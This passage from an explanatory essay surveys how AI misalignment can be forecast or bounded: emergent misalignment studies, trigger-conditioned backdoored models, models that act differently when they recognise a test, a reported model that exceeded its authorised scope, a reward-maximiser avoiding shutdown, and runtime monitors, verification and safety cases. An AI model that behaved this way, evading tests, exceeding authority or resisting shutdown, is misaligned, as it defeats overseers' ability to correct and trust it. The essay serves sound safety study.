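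Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models every few steps during training and found that misalignment appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. So a developer may be able to prevent misalignment without predicting it, but early stopping works only if the tests during training can detect the misalignment.

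### Explanations that allow some prediction

One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with evidence from *features*, which are patterns in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). One feature represents a "toxic persona", and the researchers could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening such features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

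*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines the model before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on the same small set of directions in that model's activations. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. When the researchers added them to a model that had never had the bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

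These experiments show that people can control the effect, but not that they can predict which data will cause it. Vetter and colleagues traced the harmful features back to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents, which seem a likely source of trouble, didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

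In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by a prompt's distance from the training prompts, and reject the explanation based on personas. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 other prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how malicious its answers to the 822 prompts were. Prompts whose activations were closer to the centre of the training prompts tended to get more malicious answers, and the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. For models without the bad training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern wasn't simply due to nearby prompts drawing bad answers from any model.

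The figure of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from the network layer with the strongest correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. Both methods predict which questions will draw bad answers better than they predict how misaligned a model will be overall.

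The disagreement about personas matters for monitoring, because if all misaligned models share one internal direction, a developer could watch that direction in every new model. Li and colleagues extracted such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, and the second model became more misaligned. So a monitor that works for one kind of bad data may fail for another, even if both kinds produce similar answers.

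Another way to predict misbehaviour on one subject is to measure it on a different one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad answers about one subject, such as medicine, using many different training settings. They compared the rate of bad answers on that subject, *p*₁, with the rate on another, such as do-it-yourself, *p*₂. The two rates approximately satisfied

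Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*₁),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With *α* = −1 and *β* = 0.6, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the other would be 41%.

The line was similar across models, so Mukherjee and colleagues could fit it to four of them and predict the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy (excessive flattery) and 67% for unsafe advice. One exception came when they trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. One model had a slope *β* of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

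They could also change the slope for unsafe advice by choosing which part of the network to train. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself was 0.63 when they updated only the three layers nearest the input and 0.37 when they updated only the three nearest the output. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope.

### Forecasts made before training

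All these methods except the distance-based ones need a model that has already had the bad training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast without one. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure, such as deception. To make the test realistic, they developed the forecasting method using weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with datasets not used in development.

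Leading language models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for forecasts. On a test where guessing is right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Models asked about their own future behaviour ranked the cases worse than chance.

In the researchers' own method, one AI system reads the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and a second step rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already is to it. This method was right 69.7% of the time on the same test. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, the method gave the case with the failure a higher probability about 80% of the time.

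The probabilities were only moderately informative. Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so answering "22%" every time would have given an error of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The method's error is roughly a fifth lower than that. The method also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions rather than open-ended behaviour. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of the models' conversations showed little benefit.

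### Rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 50,000 queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a widely used model could produce it many times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test in which no failures appear. Even if a model answers a query harmlessly once, it has some probability, perhaps tiny but not zero, of answering harmfully when asked again. Jones and colleagues call this the query's *elicitation probability*. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities for each token can calculate it for a specific harmful answer without waiting for that answer to appear.

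Their method extrapolates the largest of these probabilities. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by this factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of 2.67, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of 1.78, which is a probability of about 1.7%. In general, if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, the assumption is that

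−log(−log *Q*(*n*))

rises in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test. The statistics of extreme values gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular model.

They tested the method on queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the right probability 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very inaccurate. The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries underestimated it in 72%.

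In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of five percentage points.

These are the sort of statistical predictions that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum said they lacked, but they have not yet been proven to stay within an error margin fixed beforehand. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, a condition that would not hold if an attacker studied the model and changed tactics.

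### What a clean test record supports

Without an assumption about the shape of the extremes, a test with no failures supports a much weaker claim. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. An outsider who had seen a program print 10,000 even numbers could therefore put the rate of odd ones below about 3 in 10,000. With 300,000 trials and no failures, the limit is about one in 100,000. If the tester sees one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

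A failure rate of one in 100,000 still allows ten failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day. The trials also have to be independent. A tester who asks each of 3,000 questions 100 times gets 300,000 answers but has tested only 3,000 questions. If some questions always cause a failure and the rest never do, a test with no failures shows only that fewer than one question in 1,000 causes a failure.

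The rule holds only while conditions in use resemble those in the test. According to The Decoder, Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. These models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. A million clean trials without the trigger would give a correct bound for messages that lack it, but no bound for messages that contain it. More generally, if a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

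In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed how much testing it would take to confirm the failure rates that such software often has to meet, around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to hours of operation.

| Failures per hour to rule out | Hours without failure | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
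|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extrapolate the trend, but this still takes far too much testing at such low rates. They can also have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But versions by different teams often share mistakes, and testing for independence at these rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

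The same difficulty applies to the straight line that Jones and colleagues rely on. Checking that it holds as far as one query in a billion would take about a billion queries, which is the testing the method is meant to avoid. AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and each trial may take only seconds. For a short task, they can test for a failure rate of one in ten million uses, provided a cheap and reliable judge can recognise the failures. They can't do this for a project that takes an AI system a month, or for errors that nobody can undo.

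### Evidence that fits too many functions

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2024) that nobody can reliably establish that a model is aligned, however much they test it. Language models are too complex for anyone to read off what they have learned, so researchers have to infer it from the models' answers and inner workings. But any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions. For example, a model that never performs action B and one that avoids it only until 2030 would produce the same record until then. Arvan claims that for every aligned function, infinitely many misaligned ones fit the evidence equally well. He concludes that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment.

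In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (*Scientific American*, 2025), Arvan adds that society can at best handle AI as it handles people, with incentives, deterrence and correction.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument with a more modest conclusion. Suppose two hypotheses about a model imply the same behaviour in the finite set of interactions that a test can produce, but different behaviour elsewhere. Then each possible test result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro's theorem also assumes that the model may respond to signs that it is being tested, but the proof doesn't need this assumption, because the two hypotheses already imply the same behaviour throughout the test.

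He illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cross a grid of squares without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with visible guardrails. One robot has learned to avoid lava and another to follow guardrails, and both pass every test. In use, half the bridges have no guardrails, and the second robot fails.

Santos-Grueiro describes his theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility result. It applies to a given test, and a tester who thinks to remove the guardrails can easily tell these two robots apart. Other pairs of hypotheses will predict the same results on each improved test, so the theorem will still apply. But each improvement can rule out a failure that people have reason to fear.

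A common reply is that the same is true of all induction. Every observation of aspirin so far also fits the hypothesis that it will become poisonous in 2030, and people still take it. This shows that a hypothesis isn't worth worrying about just because it fits the evidence. The example also undermines Arvan's claim about probability, which depends on treating every function as equally likely. Infinitely many hypotheses predict that aspirin will turn poisonous, but their combined probability can still be tiny.

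People trust aspirin to keep working because they know a good deal about chemistry, and nothing in chemistry would make a molecule change its effects in 2030. They know much less about which functions training tends to produce. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn to misbehave only on the subject of the training data, but that general misbehaviour is the more stable and efficient solution. Experts had expected otherwise. A tester who relies on background knowledge about what networks learn therefore has less support for their conclusions than a chemist does, though experiments on emergent misalignment can add to that knowledge.

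We can also rule out some of Arvan's alternatives from how a network works. A network with fixed weights can't start to misbehave in 2030 unless its input contains a clue to the date. In practice, inputs often contain such clues, so this rules out only some of the alternatives.

Two models that answer every test question alike may still have different activations, so internal evidence can help tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only what a model does, and he says verifying alignment would take information beyond inputs and outputs. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned from aligned models, and sometimes signalled that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the sampled answers showed any.

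Arvan would answer that measurements inside a network are also finite evidence, so they too fit endlessly many functions. That is true of measurements, but not of a mathematical proof about fixed weights, where such a proof is possible. Santos-Grueiro himself calls it an open problem whether any internal feature indicates robust alignment rather than a superficial habit. Li and colleagues removed a direction from one model and got the opposite of the intended effect, which is a reason not to assume that such a feature exists. Internal evidence therefore makes some alternatives less likely but does not provide certainty.

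Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, holds that nobody can anticipate every situation a generally intelligent agent will meet. He proposes that its behaviour should instead be "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone, which is the standard for well-behaved humans and trained animals. This replaces an absolute guarantee with a statistical one. But the comparison with humans understates one risk of AI, because a person with a rare, dangerous flaw affects the people nearby, while every copy of a model has the same flaw and may be in use in millions of places.

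### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to the Reuters account, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, the limits on what it may do for its users.

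A correctly recorded test can establish a failure like this beyond reasonable doubt. If the specification is that the model never exceeds its authority, one recorded breach proves that the model doesn't meet it. A violation is easier to certify than compliance, as with Pérez-Acle's safety requirement for programs. OpenAI didn't have to predict any particular action, or explain why the model took it, to decide against a release.

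Such a test can't by itself show how often the model would exceed its authority in ordinary use. Testers often choose situations likely to provoke a breach, which makes the rate in the test too high. Users may put the model in situations that no tester thought of, which could make the rate too low. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would have had an upper limit on the failure rate for tasks like those in the test, but no proof that the model always stays within its authority.

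The same limit would apply to a retrained version, which would need fresh tests. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes the old tests, the 3/*n* rule no longer holds, because the developer has selected that version for passing them.

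## Safety guarantees that do not depend on predicting the learned part

A developer who can't prove that a model will stay within its authority can put a simpler component between the model and the things it acts on, and prove something about that component instead. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every sound method of certifying agents misses at least one safe agent, as Pérez-Acle's rulebooks do. Enforcing a limit from outside the agent avoids this problem because it doesn't require certifying the agent.

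### Monitors that overrule the learned part

With a runtime monitor, the learned part only proposes actions. A rule that engineers verified beforehand checks whether each action would keep the system within its limits, and a simple fallback controller takes over if it would not. Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha (2001) and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The fallback usually halts the system or applies a classical control method, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

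Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The car covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before the brakes engage and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while they slow it, so it needs 12 metres to stop. A monitor brakes whenever the controller's next action would leave less room than the car needs to stop.

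A car braking at a rate *b* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. Each metre it travels reduces both its remaining stopping distance and its distance to the obstacle by one metre, so if there is enough room when the brakes engage, there is enough room until the car stops. This proof doesn't depend on the learned driver's objectives, and it would still hold if the driver had retrained itself, provided that the driver couldn't alter the monitor, the sensors or the brakes.

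The 12-metre figure assumes that the car keeps a steady speed until the brakes engage. If the driver could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, the car would need 13.3 metres to stop. The designer therefore has to know the car's maximum acceleration, but doesn't have to predict whether the driver will accelerate.

On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 3 m/s every second. It then needs 2 + 100/6 metres to stop, or about 18.7. A monitor set for dry roads would brake at 12 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The designer still has to predict the road, though not the driver. The designer could assume ice everywhere, which limits the car to about 7.9 m/s when it has 12 metres of clear road. A pedestrian walking towards the car at up to 2 m/s adds up to 4.4 metres to the clearance needed on a dry road, because the car takes 2.2 seconds to stop. These are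 worst-case limits, so the designer doesn't need to forecast where any particular pedestrian will walk.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), such a monitor is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller verifiable. The controller may act freely only while the assumptions behind the guarantee hold, so engineers also need a way to detect when those assumptions fail.

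The fallback can be the hardest part to build, because some systems, such as aircraft in flight, can't simply stop the way a car usually can. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that the original design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe, and proposes a version that replaces this proof with more checking while the system runs. Adding a second copy of the monitor gives little protection, because the same software fault can affect both. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, faults shared by identical copies of software are the main concern about digital controls failing together, and that the usual defence is to use different designs.

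*Shielding* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes one type of shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

An action can be unsafe well before anything goes wrong. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres, an open valve adds 2 litres per step, and users draw up to 1 litre per step. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for at least three steps. If the learner opens it at 7 litres and nobody draws any water, the tank will overflow on the second step, and by then nothing can prevent it. The shield therefore needs three rules:

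- Never open the valve above 4 litres.
- Never leave it open above 8 litres.
- Never leave it closed below 1 litre.

If the tank starts half full with the valve closed, these rules keep it from overflowing or running dry, whatever actions the learner would otherwise take. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) formally states the general condition: a state is safe if the controller has a strategy from that state that avoids failure whatever the environment does.

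Designers need a model of the environment to work out which states are safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates this model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In a grid with an opponent, the software computes the shield for the opponent's worst possible moves. In a grid with slippery ground near lava, the shield limits the probability of reaching the lava, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

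A monitor or shield protects only against the harms its rule describes. An assistant in the car could talk a passenger into a ruinous investment without breaking the braking rule. Engineers could add a rule that blocks messages containing bank details, but nobody has a rule that reliably separates manipulation from honest advice. Even a check that works well on single messages could miss manipulation that builds up over a long conversation.

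### Bounding a network's outputs

Engineers can sometimes prove a property of the learned part itself without predicting its individual outputs. They take a set of inputs and calculate limits on what the network could output for any of them.

Consider a network with one input *x*, two neurons and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* + 1), *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The specification is that *y* never exceeds 2.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. For these inputs, 2*x* + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and so does *h*₁. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows *h*₁ to take its highest value while *h*₂ takes its lowest, which no single input can cause.

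Splitting the inputs into two ranges solves the problem. When *x* is at most 0.5, *h*₂ is zero and *y* = 2*x* + 1, which is at most 2. When *x* is above 0.5, both neurons are active and *y* = (2*x* + 1) − (2*x* − 1) = 2. These two short calculations show that *y* never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs.

Verifying a network with *n* neurons of this kind could require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verification tools avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds to prove that many neurons are always active or always inactive, and by splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

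In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to networks of this kind. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed tools 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks.

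The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, settling about 94% of the total. The smallest networks had a few hundred weights, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. Many properties concerned *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Others concerned the estimated remaining life of aircraft parts, predicted power flows in an electricity grid, and the stability of a learned flight controller. In one group of problems, the tools had to show that a safety property was an invariant for every state in a bounded region, but each state consisted of only two to six numbers.

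These results don't extend to large language models. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the biggest network in the competition. The competition included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but transformers are hard to verify, and the designers of one group of problems kept them to two or three layers and under 80,000 weights. Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to make verification easier, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

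A proof about a network also depends on the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 94 such answers and the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network in use may behave differently on an input very close to the limit. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply a proof whenever they claim that a property holds, so that a separate program can check the claim.

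One of the language problems shows how much a specification can leave out. A small network has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Researchers rephrased each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the results. They then use a tool to try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A rephrasing that nobody thought of could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A similar proof about persuasion would require a mathematical description of the set of manipulative messages, which nobody has.

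### Checking the answer instead of its producer

For some tasks, people can check each of an AI system's answers without knowing how the system works. If a system gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, however the system found them. A short program can likewise check a formal proof, even if a dishonest AI wrote it.

The method suits tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, gives *Lyapunov functions* as the standard example of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Suppose a system moves from the state (*x*, *y*) to (0.9*y*, −0.9*x*) at every step. Either number can grow in a single step, as when (0, 1) becomes (0.9, 0). But the Lyapunov function *x*² + *y*² falls to 81% of its previous value at each step, so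 the system never gets further from (0, 0) than it started. For a complicated system, an AI could search for such a function while a small trusted program checks whatever it proposes.

How easy an answer is to check also depends on what it claims. A delivery company can quickly confirm that a proposed route visits every address and is under 100 km long. Confirming that no shorter route exists may take far more work, unless the AI supplies a proof. For many tasks, such as writing a business plan or advising a patient, nobody has a complete test for whether an answer is good.

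Even a perfect check covers only what the specification requires. If a specification requires only that a program output a list in ascending order, a program that always outputs an empty list passes, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and wants tools that help people find mistakes in both.

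Checking answers can reduce the risk of harms that nobody has specified, but only indirectly, by limiting what the AI can output. An AI that sends its operators long explanations along with a correct proof can still try to persuade them. If it can only choose one of 32 valid timetables, each answer carries at most five bits of information, which is too little to convey much of an argument. This restriction also means that the AI can do nothing except choose timetables.

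### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 others, combines these methods into a general approach. In the braking example, the world model describes the car and the road, the specification is that the moving car never touches the obstacle, and the verifier checks the stopping-distance proof. The paper argues that developers of AI above some level of risk or capability should have to demonstrate such guarantees themselves, as makers of other safety-critical systems do.

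The most serious objection is that a proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a billion within the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as ice. Nobody can then claim an overall risk much below 1% without knowing more about what happens on ice, and a better proof wouldn't help.

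Defenders can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. A designer who doesn't know how slippery the road is can let the braking rate be anything between 3 and 8 m/s² and prove the property for the whole range. If the sensor's distance readings may be wrong by half a metre, the designer can add half a metre to the margin. Ammann's programme would also use monitors that check during use whether observations still agree with the model. A car could brake gently from time to time to test the grip, and slow down if the grip is weaker than expected.

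These replies work well for cars, power grids and software, where people know which quantities matter and can limit them, but much less well for a system that talks to millions of people. One form of specification that Ammann describes limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been had the system done nothing. For persuasion, that would require a model of how people's beliefs would have changed without the AI. A cautious model would have to assign almost any message some probability of persuading someone to do something harmful, so verifiers might be able to certify only a system that sends no messages.

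Another objection is that someone who receives a proof has to know that it describes the machine actually in use. A company could prove one controller safe and install another, or change the hardware after an inspection. Ammann treats this as an open problem and mentions confidential computing and supply-chain security as fields that might help. A country relying on another country's guarantee would need evidence that the proof matches the machine, as well as the proof itself.

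### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

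The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. The programme's director had expected to select no teams, because general progress in AI seemed likely to produce many of the required abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

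The programme now concentrates on using AI to build systems that people can verify, starting with computer security. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proving that software meets its specification has historically taken a great deal of human work, which has grown quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in commercial use. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones.

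The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its change of direction is weak evidence about whether the original approach could work, because ARIA's stated reasons were rapid AI progress and poor political prospects, not a failed proof. But the new aims are easier to meet. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the AI that wrote it is safe.

### Certifying that a system accepts correction

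A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. People might be able to specify this safety property without listing every possible harm. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first shows that a single reward can't secure corrigibility in every environment. Suppose an agent gets no reward after it shuts down, and one action permanently sets its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. If the agent maximises total reward, it will take that action and avoid being shut down.

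Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate rewards, in order of priority, for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for violating the safety goals. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the agent can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off, the best policy always waits when it can, never lies and keeps the switch working.

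A real agent would have to learn these rewards and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure in the one-round game is then at most

*C*(*ε*_control + 4*ε*_model),

where *ε*_control is the value lost through imperfect planning, *ε*_model is the largest error in the learned rewards, and *C* depends on the weights. For example, let the weights be 50, 40, 20, 10 and 1, let the task reward lie between −1 and 1, and let the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect be 0.5. *C* is then about 0.39. If both errors are 0.01, the agent fails at most about 2% of the time.

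This bound depends on a limit on the model error that must hold for every possible history of the game, including untested ones. Measuring the average error on a sample doesn't establish that limit. Nayebi says the remaining problem is the ordinary one of collecting good data and making models generalise. That is fair, but how trained models generalise is also what has surprised people most, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

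Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, then considers agents that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But for a fixed number of steps, Nayebi shows that an algorithm that makes random choices can certify safety in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A developer could also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince an outsider that the certificate is valid without revealing the details of the agent. The certificate would cover only the stated period, so the developer would have to renew it.

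Corrigibility helps with unspecified harms because a person can stop the system without having foreseen what it would do. But Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good if the human lets it. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that the human switches the system off whenever acting would be worse than stopping, given the available information. Persuasion could undermine this assumption. The reward for truthfulness requires every statement to be true, but an agent can mislead someone by choosing which true statements to make.

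### Safety cases

No single proof covers everything that could go wrong with a large AI system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with similar problems by writing a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers do the same before developing or releasing their most advanced systems, and counts a system as safe enough if it doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

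Suppose a company wants to argue that an AI agent in training can't send data to the outside world. It might rest the argument on three claims: the network blocks every outside address, the agent can't change the network's settings, and nobody has connected the training computers to another network. It could prove the first claim from the configuration, support the second with attempts to break in, and check the third by inspection. If the argument depends on all three claims, the company is 99% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 97% sure of the conclusion. If the company writes the argument down, outsiders can see which claims to challenge.

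On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any *frontier reinforcement learning run*, meaning reward-based training of a company's most advanced models. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The paper acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

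Under OpenAI's guidelines, people should try to refute a safety case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), the safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors it in real time. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior leaders who review the case include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

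The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. A safety case is therefore a conditional guarantee, which the company should withdraw when one of its conditions fails. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that models needed a safety review before each new stage of development or use.

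The people who judge these cases work for the company that wants to train the model. Even with a veto, they still have reasons to let a training run continue. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the evidence, but this helps only if they have the skill and independence to reject a weak argument.

Unlike a proof, a safety case can address a harm that nobody can define exactly. A developer worried about persuasion could run trials to measure how much a model changes people's opinions, limit who can use it, and watch for complaints. Reviewers could then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The reliability of their judgement would depend on whether the trial participants resembled the model's later users and whether the reviewers had thought of the forms of influence that turned out to matter.
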